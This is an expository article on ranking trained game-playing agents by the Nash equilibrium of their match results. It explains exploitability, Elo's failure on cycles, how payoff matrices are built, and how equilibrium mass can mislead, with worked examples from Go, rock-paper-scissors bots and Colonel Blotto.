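# Ranking learned policies by the Nash equilibrium of their matches, and what an equilibrium cannot prove

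## The basic ideas: policies, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

Equilibrium-based ranking compares trained game-playing agents using only the results of their matches against one another. An evaluator collects the results in a table and treats the table as a game in which each move is a choice of which agent to send. A standard solution for such a game is the Nash equilibrium, which here is a set of agents and a probability of sending each. Several rating methods start from that set. The idea grew out of simulations of automated bidding and pricing around 2000, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it for agents that play Go, poker and similar games.

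### Why agents play each other

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so a Go program can't be graded against an answer key the way an image classifier can. The evidence that it plays well is that it wins. Human experts are the natural opponents, but Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human expertise exists for only some tasks and is expensive to engage. Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, has also taken some agents so far past human level that, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) argued in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, other agents are the only real test left.

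The same practice is now used for large language models. Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle run Game Arena, where models play each other in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) favors games because a fixed set of test questions stops being useful once models score near the top or have seen the questions in training, whereas an opponent keeps posing new problems. Game Arena turns the wins and losses into one strength number per model.

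Such numbers are relative. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) warn that a ranking built from matches can change with small details, such as which other agents took part.

### Policies, pools and the meta-game

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show the main concepts exactly. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. If a tie instead scored −1 for both players, they would share an interest in avoiding ties, and the game would be general-sum, the term for games whose payoffs need not sum to zero. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, while bargaining is general-sum because a failed deal can hurt both sides.

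A policy is a fixed rule for choosing moves, given what the player has seen so far. "Always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%". More elaborate policies react to the opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 hand-written bots from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s, with matches of 1,000 rounds. One bot, Copybot, plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous move. Iocainebot, which won the first competition, makes several predictions about the opponent and follows whichever strategy would have done best so far. Both bots vary their play during a match, but they are still policies because the rule that generates the play stays the same. A neural network whose training has finished is a policy in the same sense.

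The base game is the game that the policies play, here a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors. The pool is the finite set of policies that an evaluator has matched against each other. The payoff matrix is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is policy *i*'s average result against policy *j*. For the competition bots, this is a 43-by-43 table, and each entry is an average over 1,000 matches.

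The table defines a game in which two players each pick a policy from the pool and the matching entry gives the payoff. In this meta-game, a move is a choice of policy, such as "send Iocainebot", rather than a move in the base game, such as "rock". Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald call it the "empirical game" in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024) and stress that it is only a model. It typically covers a fraction of the strategies that the base game allows, and its payoffs are noisy because they are estimated from simulations.

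If the pool contains only always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors, the meta-game has the same payoff table as a single round of rock-paper-scissors. The definitions that follow therefore apply to both games.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A player can also use a mixture, which is a probability distribution over policies, and draw one policy from it before each match. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities that a mixture gives to always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors. Against this mixture, always-paper earns *r* − *s* on average, since it beats rock and loses to scissors. Always-rock earns *s* − *p*, and always-scissors earns *p* − *r*. A policy that earns the most against a mixture is a best response to it. For example, always-rock is a best response to the 20/20/60 player because it earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round, which is the most any policy can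 earn.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of mixtures, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own mixture alone. Write u_i for player *i*'s expected payoff, σ_i for its equilibrium mixture and σ_−i for the equilibrium mixtures of everyone else. The condition is then

u_i(σ_i, σ_−i) ≥ u_i(π, σ_−i) for every player *i* and every policy π that *i* could switch to.

In rock-paper-scissors, only the even mixture can be part of a Nash equilibrium. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the opponent's average payoffs from replying with paper, rock and scissors are *r* − *s*, *s* − *p* and *p* − *r*. These add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent has a profitable reply. A player losing to that reply would do better to switch to the even mixture, which breaks even on average against everything,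 so in an equilibrium all three payoffs must be zero. That happens only when *r* = *p* = *s* = 1/3.

The support of a mixture is the set of policies that it plays with probability above zero. Here it is the whole pool.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium mixture is guaranteed an average payoff of at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. This guarantee does not hold in general-sum games, where two equilibria of the same game can also give a player quite different payoffs.

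Exploitability measures how far a policy or mixture falls short of the guarantee. It is the amount a best-responding opponent gains beyond the value of the game. Per round, exploitability is 1 for always-rock, 0.4 for the 20/20/60 player and 0 for the even mixture.

A policy's exploitability depends on the set of opponents from which the best response is chosen. If a pool holds only always-rock and always-paper, the equilibrium of its meta-game puts all its probability on always-paper. No opponent from the pool gains anything against always-paper, so its exploitability within the pool is 0. In the base game, an opponent who plays scissors beats it every round, so its exploitability there is 1, the maximum.

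The gap appears in real pools too. For each of their bots, Lanctot and colleagues found the opponent in the pool that did best against it. These opponents won by an average of 316 points per 1,000-round match. When they trained learning algorithms to beat each bot, the average margin rose to 420. That figure is a lower bound, since a better learner might have won by more.

Their results also show that a player can be hard to exploit without being good at winning. A player who chose uniformly at random averaged 0 points a match against the 43 bots, as expected in theory. Greenberg, the bot that won the second competition, averaged 288 and lost by fewer than 4 points to the opponent it did worst against. Choosing uniformly at random, which is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, keeps a player from losing on average but does not exploit opponents' mistakes.

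Exploitability in the whole base game is an attractive measure because it does not depend on any pool, but computing it exactly requires a best response, which means going through the entire tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues estimate that this is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version (about 10^160) and Go (about 10^170). They add that exploitability can be uninformative even when it can be computed. A strong chess program with one hidden losing line and a program that resigns on move one are equally exploitable, because an ideal opponent beats both every time.

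Researchers therefore settle for approximations in larger games. *NashPG* (2025), which presents a method for training agents towards equilibrium, reports exact exploitability for two miniature poker games. For larger games it uses a new opponent, trained for 10,000 updates to beat the fixed policy, along with head-to-head matches. The evaluation of those games therefore still depends on match results.

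### Transitive strength, cycles and Elo

The simplest way to use such a table is to rank the agents from strongest to weakest. This works when strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The standard counterexample is rock-paper-scissors, a cycle in which each policy beats one rival and loses to the other. Most real tables contain both transitive and cyclic relationships. Balduzzi and colleagues show that any table splits exactly into a transitive part and a cyclic part once win probabilities are converted to log-odds.

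Elo, the rating system devised for chess, captures only the transitive part. It gives each agent *i* a rating r_i and predicts

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls in proportion to how far the result departed from the prediction. The formula also implies that odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, Elo must predict that A beats C at 6 to 1. If the observed odds for A against C are different, no set of ratings can reproduce all three figures.

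Real Go programs have beaten one another in a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues used published results for seven variants of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. An AlphaGo variant that used a network to judge positions won 70% of its games against a variant that used a network to propose moves. The move-proposing variant beat Zen every time, but Zen beat the position-judging variant in 60% of games. The Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

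An artificial example from the same paper isolates the problem. Agents A, B and C form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The evaluator then adds a clone of C, a policy whose results are identical to C's. The first four columns of numbers give the probability that the row agent beats the column agent.

| | A | B | C | Clone of C | Elo before the clone | Elo after the clone |
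|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −63 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | +63 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone of C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0 |

Elo ratings settle where each agent's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Before the clone is added, every row adds up to 1.5, so all three agents are rated 0 and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing, while the true figure is 90% or 10%. The ratings match each agent's average win rate but are no use for predicting individual pairings.

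Adding the clone gives A one more opponent that it nearly always loses to and B one more that it nearly always beats. A's row now adds up to 1.6 and B's to 2.4. The paper reports ratings of −63 for A and +63 for B (solving the condition exactly gives about −72 and +72). Neither agent plays differently, but B is now rated 126 points above A, so the formula gives A about a 33% chance of beating B, even though A wins 90% of their matches.

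This can happen without anyone cheating. Two neural networks with different parameters may play in effectively the same way, and an evaluator cannot tell by inspecting them. Some training methods also use Elo to decide which agents to keep, so a distorted rating affects the next generation of agents.

This matters more when the table is more cyclic. Ranking agents by a single number does little harm when strength is close to transitive and the pool has few near-duplicates. Plomecka and colleagues still convert their results to the Elo scale, and they note that Elo was a reliable baseline in the experiments in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), which compared ranking methods by how far their rankings were from a known true order.

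### From simulated markets to ranked agents

The equilibrium approach began as a way of studying markets too complicated to write down as equations. In his 2001 dissertation, William Walsh simulated bidding strategies in a supply chain, estimated what each combination of strategies earned and looked for equilibria among them. He then joined a group at IBM, and their joint 2002 paper analysed pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three rule-of-thumb strategies. Wellman and colleagues credit that paper with making the first explicit case for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation. In *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman (2006) gave the approach its name and a procedure. *A Hybrid Simulation-based Duopoly Game Framework for Analysis of Supply Chain* (2020) summarises the procedure in three steps: choose candidate strategies, estimate the payoff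 matrix by simulation, then solve it and check how good the solution is in the original game.

Deep reinforcement learning provided a new source of strategies. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles, an algorithm that grows the pool by training new policies against mixtures of the existing ones. A year later, Balduzzi and colleagues introduced Nash averaging, which rates each policy by its expected payoff against one particular equilibrium of the meta-game. Adding copies of a policy to the pool does not change these ratings.

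The equilibrium's support is often read as the list of winners. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes it that way and notes that voting theorists know the same equilibrium as a maximal lottery. This reading is hard to dispute when one agent beats every other, because the equilibrium then puts all its probability on that agent. It is harder to accept for always-rock, which has probability 1/3 in the three-policy pool's equilibrium, the same as its two rivals, but lost to the 43 competition bots by an average of 610 points in matches of 1,000 rounds. What, then, does being in the support show about a policy?

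## Building a payoff matrix from round-robin matches

The equilibrium is computed only from the payoff matrix, so what a policy's membership in the support can show depends on how the matrix was built. The usual method is a round robin, in which every policy in the pool plays every other one a fixed number of times. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used this method for a simulated volleyball game with three drones a side in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They drew ten policies at random from all those they had trained, including ones from rival training methods. They played 500 games per pairing, picked the serving side at random each time and put the win rates in a 10-by-10 table. They then used the equilibrium of that table as a test opponent for their newest policy.

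### Choosing the rows

A row can be any fixed way of playing. Wellman and colleagues discuss a table whose 56 rows are checkpoints of the chess program AlphaZero, copies saved at different points in its training. Rows can be variants of one program, like the versions of AlphaGo that *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) compares. A row can also represent human players within a band of ratings, as in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021), which started from more than a billion online games between people.

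Choosing what each row represents is harder when comparing training algorithms rather than finished networks, because the same algorithm can produce policies that play quite differently when started from different random seeds. In a negotiation game, two runs may settle on different conventions for making offers. Li and Wellman trained 17 methods with ten seeds each and simulated 20,000 negotiations for every pair of resulting policies. Each row in their meta-game represents an algorithm as a mixture that picks one of its ten policies at random, so each entry averages a 10-by-10 block of results. They also resampled the seeds to see how much their conclusions depended on them.

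Averaging over seeds suits someone deciding which algorithm to train with, but it can hide differences between runs. Suppose half of an algorithm's runs at rock-paper-scissors end in always-rock and the other half in always-scissors. The algorithm's average payoff against always-paper is 0, as in an even match, even though each run either wins all its games or loses all of them. Someone about to deploy a particular network needs a row for that network. One row per checkpoint gives the finest detail, but neighbouring checkpoints often play almost alike, so the many extra matches add little information.

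### Playing the matches and swapping seats

In many games one seat is better than the other. White has an edge in chess, so a policy that always played White would look stronger than it is. Swapping seats for half of each pairing's games corrects for this. If A wins 60% of its games against B when A moves first and 48% when B moves first, A's overall win rate is 54%.

The same step in symbols shows what cancels. Let f_ij be policy *i*'s average payoff when *i* moves first against *j*. In a zero-sum game, *i* earns −f_ji when it moves second, so its average over both seats is

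a_ij = (f_ij − f_ji) / 2.

If moving first helps every policy by the same amount, that advantage appears in both f_ij and f_ji and cancels out. If it helps some policies more than others, the difference stays in the entry, which is then the average result when a coin toss decides who moves first.

Swapping *i* and *j* in the formula flips the sign, so a_ji = −a_ij, and every policy scores 0 against itself. A matrix with this property is antisymmetric. The value of its meta-game is 0, because either player can get an expected payoff of 0 by using the same mixture as the opponent.

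Zhang and colleagues choose the server at random, which gives the same average in the long run, but one policy may happen to serve more often than the other, which a fixed schedule avoids. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tests language models on ten board games and includes three simple programs as reference points. In each game, each program plays six three-player matches, two in each seat. The opponents, seats and random seeds are the same for all three programs, so none of them has easier matches.

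Some games have roles that differ in more than the order of play. In the board game Scotland Yard, one player is a fugitive and the others are detectives. Li and Wellman handle such games by giving each row one policy per role. Before each match, they randomly choose one of the *N*! ways to assign the *N* players to roles, and each player uses its policy for its assigned role. This adds a random first step to the base game, which makes sense if skill in every role matters equally.

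When players have different roles, the evaluator can keep those roles apart. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate payoff table for each role. One player then chooses among fugitives and the other among detectives, and the equilibrium has a separate mixture for each. Separate tables preserve information that is lost by averaging over seats. For example, a policy that wins every game moving first and loses every game moving second has the same 50% average win rate as a policy that is evenly matched from both seats.

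### From win rates to payoffs

Let *w* be a policy's win rate against an opponent, with a draw counted as half a win. Evaluators convert *w* into a payoff using either 2*w* − 1, which is the average score when a win counts +1 and a loss −1, or the log-odds, log(*w*/(1 − *w*)), with the natural logarithm. The opponent's win rate is 1 − *w*, so its payoff is 1 − 2*w* or log((1 − *w*)/*w*). Each is the negative of the policy's payoff, so both conversions produce an antisymmetric matrix.

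| Win rate | 2*w* − 1 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The log-odds are about twice 2*w* − 1 for close matches, but the two scales diverge for lopsided ones. Raising *w* from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.018 to 2*w* − 1 but more than two units to the log-odds.

Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds because Elo is simplest on that scale. When Elo's predictions are right, each entry is the difference between two ratings. The advantage of 2*w* − 1 is that a mixture's expected payoff is the average score it would get from its matches. An average of log-odds can't be read this way, since one near-certain win can outweigh several narrow losses.

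A perfect record has infinite log-odds, so evaluators have to cap the win rate at, say, 99%, or add a fictitious half-win and half-loss to every pairing. With the second method, 100 wins out of 100 give log-odds of 5.3 and 1,000 out of 1,000 give 7.6, so the matrix entry depends partly on how many games the evaluator chose to run.

This can change the equilibrium. The cycle between Zen and two AlphaGo variants, described earlier, contains one perfect record, the move-proposing variant's 100% win rate against Zen. The equilibrium of this three-program game assigns these probabilities.

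| Payoff scale | Position-judging variant | Move-proposing variant | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*w* − 1 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Log-odds, capped at 99% | 78.6% | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| Log-odds, capped at 99.9% | 84.6% | 5.0% | 10.4% |

All three rows use the same match results and differ only in the conversion. The position-judging variant's share rises by 22 percentage points because of a match it did not play in.

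The conversion from win rates to payoffs can also change which policies are in the support. For example, a fourth program might win 60% of its games against the position-judging variant, 20% against the move-proposing variant and 30% against Zen. On the 2*w* − 1 scale, it would lose an average of 0.05 points a game against the equilibrium in the first row, so it would stay outside the support. On the log-odds scale with a 99% cap, it would gain about 0.10 against the equilibrium in the second row. That mixture would no longer be an equilibrium, and any new one would have to include the fourth program.

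### The cost of a full table, and cells nobody played

A two-player round robin among *n* policies needs n(n − 1)/2 pairings, because the diagonal is 0 and a_ji follows from a_ij. Doubling the number of policies therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairings. Zhang and colleagues' ten policies make 45 pairings, or 22,500 games at 500 per pairing. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) ran a round robin among 50 agents trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens, for a total of 1,225 pairings.

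The table grows quickly with the number of players, because *n* policies can fill *k* seats in n^k ways. If only the number of players using each policy matters, and not their seats, the count falls to the binomial coefficient C(n + k − 1, k). For three policies and six players, Tuyls and colleagues give 28 combinations instead of 729. Large pools still produce too many combinations, with 292,825 for 50 policies in a four-player game. When each role has its own pool, the size of the table is the product of the pool sizes, as *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) sets out.

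Many tables therefore have empty cells. Match records collected for another purpose also have them, because nobody arranged for every pair to meet. Sanjaya and colleagues filled their empty cells with the scores Elo predicts. This is an awkward choice in a study of cycles, because Elo cannot represent them, although most of the gaps are presumably between rating bands so far apart that their players seldom meet.

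*Low-rank completion* makes the weaker assumption that a few hidden traits of each policy explain all its results. It estimates these traits from the cells that have data and uses them to predict the empty cells. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) compares completing win rates, odds and log-odds, and finds that log-odds generally lead to the smallest ranking errors.

Wellman and colleagues compared such a guess with simulation results in an auction where three bidders each offer a fixed fraction of what an item is worth to them. The table covered fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and they estimated the payoff of a 0.4 bidder against two 0.3 bidders by averaging neighbouring entries. The estimate was 47.85, and 10,000 simulations gave 50.48. Interpolation is possible here because each strategy is a number, whereas two neural networks have no obvious midpoint.

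An evaluator can also leave some cells empty. Checking whether a mixture is an equilibrium requires the results of the policies in its support against everyone, but not the results of the other policies among themselves. For a three-policy mixture in a pool of 50, that is 144 of the 1,225 pairings, but the evaluator must first have a candidate mixture to check. Wellman and colleagues describe a search method that repeatedly takes the most promising candidate so far and simulates one more alternative to it. They report that it typically confirms a good approximation after filling a small fraction of the table. In the worst case, finding an exact equilibrium requires every cell. Game Arena also chooses its pairings adaptively instead of playing them all equally often.

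### Separating strength from cycles

Simple arithmetic splits the completed matrix into a part that a ranking can represent and a part that it cannot. Suppose A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%. On the 2*w* − 1 scale, the matrix is as follows.

| | A | B | C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

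Each policy's rating is the average of its row. In the transitive part of the matrix, each entry is the row policy's rating minus the column policy's. Subtracting the transitive part from the original matrix leaves the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Original entry | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C against A | −(−0.1) = 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

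The remainder is a pure game of rock-paper-scissors. Each policy gains 0.3 from one rival and loses 0.3 to the other, so it averages 0 and the remainder has no effect on the ratings. This split is called the Hodge decomposition, and every antisymmetric matrix has exactly one. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squared entries add up to that of the original matrix. Over the three pairings, the sums are 0.06 for the transitive part and 0.27 for the cyclic part, so the cyclic part accounts for about 82% of the original's 0.33.

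Summing the entries around each loop of three policies shows whether a matrix has a cyclic part. If every loop sums to 0, ratings alone explain the whole matrix. Here the loop of A against B, B against C and C against A sums to 0.9, and dividing by the number of policies gives the 0.3 found above. Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same test to log-odds, where a sum of 0 around every loop means that some set of Elo ratings predicts every win rate exactly.

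The transitive part ranks A first, B second and C last. It predicts that A beats C in 60% of their games, but A actually wins 45%. The ratings are enough to find the policy that does best against a random member of the pool, but not to prepare for opponents who choose their policies carefully, because the cyclic part determines which policy is best against each opponent. The equilibrium of this matrix gives A and C a probability of 4/9 each and B only 1/9, so C, which has the lowest average win rate, gets the same probability as A, which has the highest.

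Row averages are only one way to summarise a row, and counting the opponents beaten can give a different ranking. In Ananda Kumar's round robin, the agent that won the most games came eighth by number of opponents beaten, because winning by a large margin against a weak agent raises the average but still counts as one opponent beaten. He also found that 15% of the trios drawn from the top 20 agents formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If coin tosses decided every pairing, 25% of trios would form a cycle, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three matches are cycles. Some of his cycles could be chance results between agents of nearly equal strength.

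### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix describes only one pool of players, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that rankings computed from it are subject to "garbage in, garbage out". One of Ananda Kumar's training recipes had agents practise against fixed outside opponents as well as copies of themselves. Its agents were the hardest to beat for all four outsiders he tested (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models), but they finished 17.7th on average in a playoff among 20 trained agents. An evaluator would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the recipe depending on whether the pool held outsiders or trained agents.

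A change in the rules can also reverse a result. Li and Wellman's pool included two hand-written negotiators: Tough, which never accepts an offer, and Soft, which always does. In a version with ten rounds and no penalty for delay, Tough averaged 4.0 points against the pool and Soft 3.8. Tough averaged 2.7 and Soft 4.4 in a second version, where talks could break down after any round and a deal lost value the longer it took. A simulator may also not match reality. Zhang and colleagues caution that policies trained in their simulator are unlikely to work on physical drones without adjustment.

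Finally, each entry is an average over a limited number of games. If two policies are evenly matched, the standard error after 500 games is about 2 percentage points, but the equilibrium calculation uses the measured win rate as if it were exact.

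## Computing the equilibrium and reading its support

Finding an equilibrium of a finished payoff matrix is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software solves quickly even for hundreds of policies. The solution gives each policy a probability, called its mass. A policy that beats all the others gets all the mass, but in a pool with cycles, a policy with a poor record can also have a large mass, so mass is not a reliable measure of strength.

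### The linear program

Write a_ij for policy *i*'s payoff against policy *j*, A for the whole antisymmetric matrix and p_i for the probability of policy *i* in a mixture p. Against policy *j*, the mixture earns an average of p_1·a_1j + p_2·a_2j + … + p_n·a_nj. The linear program looks for the mixture whose worst result is as good as possible:

maximise v, subject to Σ_i p_i·a_ij ≥ v for every policy *j*, Σ_i p_i = 1 and every p_i ≥ 0.

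The highest possible v is the value of the game, which is 0 because the matrix is antisymmetric. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some mixture achieves it.

An evaluator can therefore set v to 0 and look for any mixture that satisfies

pᵀA ≥ 0,

which means that the mixture earns at least 0 against every policy in the pool. If both players use such a mixture, neither gains by switching, so it is an equilibrium.

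The three-policy matrix from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. In it, A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.1.

| Opponent | The mixture must earn at least 0 | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4·p_B + 0.1·p_C ≥ 0 | p_C ≥ 4·p_B |
| B | 0.4·p_A − 0.4·p_C ≥ 0 | p_A ≥ p_C |
| C | −0.1·p_A + 0.4·p_B ≥ 0 | 4·p_B ≥ p_A |

Together the conditions give p_A ≥ p_C ≥ 4·p_B ≥ p_A. The chain starts and ends with p_A, so all its terms are equal, and the only solution is 4/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 4/9 for C.

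Sanjaya and colleagues write the same condition as Ap ≤ 0, which means that no policy earns more than 0 against the mixture. The appendix of Balduzzi and colleagues mistakenly reverses the inequality to Ap ≥ 0, so a program based on it will find a mixture that no policy loses to. A policy that loses to all the others is a solution to the reversed inequality. The mistake is easy to miss when testing the program on rock-paper-scissors, because both versions give the even mixture.

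Numerical solvers return approximate answers. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) ran their solver until no policy could earn more than 0.0001 against the mixture. A solver may give a policy a probability of 0.0000001 when the exact value is 0, so an evaluator has to choose a cutoff to list the support.

### Why all members of the support earn the same

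Let e_i be policy *i*'s average payoff against an equilibrium mixture p. No policy gains anything against p, so every e_i is 0 or negative. The mixture's payoff against itself is the average of these numbers, weighted by mass:

p_1·e_1 + p_2·e_2 + … + p_n·e_n = 0.

No policy earns more than 0 against the equilibrium mixture, and the average of the policies' payoffs, weighted by their mass in the mixture, is 0. Any policy in the support that earned less than 0 would pull this average below 0, so each one earns exactly 0, whether its mass is 90% or 1%. Policies outside the support earn 0 or less. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) proves that they all earn strictly less than 0 if there is only one equilibrium.

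The masses make every member break even against the mixture, so a member's mass does not measure how well it does against the mixture.

A policy in the support that loses to some of the other members must beat at least one of them, and one can be enough. A policy that does worse than some rival against every opponent can't be in the support. The rival earns at most 0 against the equilibrium mixture, so the policy would earn less than 0, while every member earns exactly 0.

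### An agent that beats every other agent

If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium gives it probability 1. This agent would earn more than 0 against any mixture that gave some probability to the others, so no such mixture can be an equilibrium.

Tuyls and colleagues report, for example, that the full version of AlphaGo beat every other program in their data. This version combined the move-proposing and position-judging networks with fast simulated games. It won 95% of its games against a version without the position-judging network and 99% against a version without the simulated games. In any pool of these programs that included the full version, the equilibrium would put all its mass on that version.

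An agent that beats every rival gets all the equilibrium mass, however narrow its wins. Suppose agent 1 wins 51% of its games against each of nine rivals, and agent 2 wins 49% against agent 1 and 99% against each of the other eight. Agent 2's average win rate is 93% and agent 1's is 51%, but agent 1 has all the mass. Agent 1 is the sensible choice if the opponent can choose agent 2 every time, but agent 2 is much better against an opponent drawn at random from the pool.

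A milder case comes from Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, and the player who wins more battlefields wins the game. Tuyls and colleagues used records of Facebook games with 100 troops and five battlefields. They treated different orderings of the same five numbers as one strategy and assumed that players order them at random. Against everything people played, 36/35/24/3/2 won 74% of the time and 37/37/21/3/2 won 73%. In a pool of these two and 35/35/26/2/2, the equilibrium puts all its probability on 37/37/21/3/2, because that division scores 67% against 36/35/24/3/2 and 75% against 35/35/26/2/2.

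### Three agents in a cycle

When no agent beats all the others, the equilibrium has to mix more than one agent. Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 by a margin *a*, agent 2 beats agent 3 by *b*, and agent 3 beats agent 1 by *c*, with all three margins positive. All three agents must be in the support. If one were missing, all the probability would be on the winner of the match between the other two. The missing agent beats that winner, so this would not be an equilibrium.

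Since all three are members, each earns 0 against the mixture:

| Agent | Payoff against the mixture | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a·p_2 − c·p_3 = 0 | p_2 : p_3 = c : a |
| 2 | b·p_3 − a·p_1 = 0 | p_3 : p_1 = a : b |
| 3 | c·p_1 − b·p_2 = 0 | p_1 : p_2 = b : c |

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the masses are

(p_1, p_2, p_3) = (b, c, a) / (a + b + c).

Each agent's mass is proportional to the margin of the one match it does not play in. Agent 1's own results, *a* and *c*, appear only in the denominator, so its mass falls when it loses to agent 3 by more, and even when it beats agent 2 by more.

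For example, if all three margins are 0.2, each winner takes 60% of the games and each agent has a mass of 1/3. If agent 1 then improves against agent 2 and wins 90% of their games, *a* rises to 0.8, and the masses become 1/6 for agent 1, 1/6 for agent 2 and 2/3 for agent 3. Agent 1's improvement has halved its own mass and doubled that of agent 3, whose play has not changed.

This happens because agent 1 now earns 0.2 against the old, even mixture, so a player facing that mixture would always choose agent 1. The best reply to agent 1 is agent 3. Agent 1 breaks even again only when agent 3 is four times as common as agent 2, because each loss to agent 3 is a quarter the size of each win against agent 2. An evaluator who tracked an agent's progress by its mass would have recorded this improvement as a decline.

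A similar effect appears in ecological models in which three species prey on one another in a cycle. *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (2008) describes a "law of the weakest" for populations of more than about 100 individuals, in which the species that reproduces most slowly by preying on its victim is the most likely to survive. A slow predator leaves more of its prey alive, and that prey eats more of the species that hunts the slow predator.

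*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) considers cycles of any length in which each policy beats one neighbour, loses to the other and draws with the rest. Whatever the margins, at least one equilibrium gives every policy positive probability, though there may be other equilibria.

### The Go programs again

The formula gives the equilibrium of the cycle between Zen and two AlphaGo variants. On the 2*w* − 1 scale, the position-judging variant beats the move-proposing variant by *a* = 0.4, the move-proposing variant beats Zen by *b* = 1, and Zen beats the position-judging variant by *c* = 0.2. Dividing each margin by their sum, 1.6, gives the masses below.

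| Program | Average payoff against the other two | Mass | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-judging variant | +0.1 | 1/1.6 = 62.5% | −0.2, against Zen |
| Move-proposing variant | +0.3 | 0.2/1.6 = 12.5% | −0.4, against the position-judging variant |
| Zen | −0.4 | 0.4/1.6 = 25% | −1, against the move-proposing variant |

The move-proposing variant has the best average win rate but the smallest equilibrium mass, so ranking the programs by mass would put it last. Zen wins only 30% of its games overall but has twice that variant's mass.

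The contrast is stronger on the log-odds scale. With win rates capped at 99%, the move-proposing variant's mass falls to about 7%, but it still has the best average, at +1.87 against +0.22 for the position-judging variant and −2.10 for Zen. The choice of cap matters so much because it determines *b*, and in the formula the position-judging variant's mass is proportional to *b*. As the cap approaches 100%, *b* grows without limit and that variant's mass approaches 100%, even though Zen beats it in most of their games.

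### Mass and the best choice against real opponents

Three of the most popular divisions in the Facebook Blotto data form a cycle. The even split, 20/20/20/20/20, always beats 10/10/35/35/10, which beats 1/32/33/1/33 in 90% of matches. The third division always beats the even split. The margins are 1, 0.8 and 1, so the equilibrium gives the even split a mass of 0.8/2.8, or about 29%, and each of the other two about 36%.

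People chose differently. Among players who used one of the three allocations, Tuyls and colleagues found that 60% chose the even split, 25% chose 1/32/33/1/33 and 15% chose 10/10/35/35/10.

| Division | Equilibrium mass | Share of human players | Payoff against the human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/20/20/20/20 | 29% | 60% | −0.10 |
| 1/32/33/1/33 | 36% | 25% | +0.48 |
| 10/10/35/35/10 | 36% | 15% | −0.40 |

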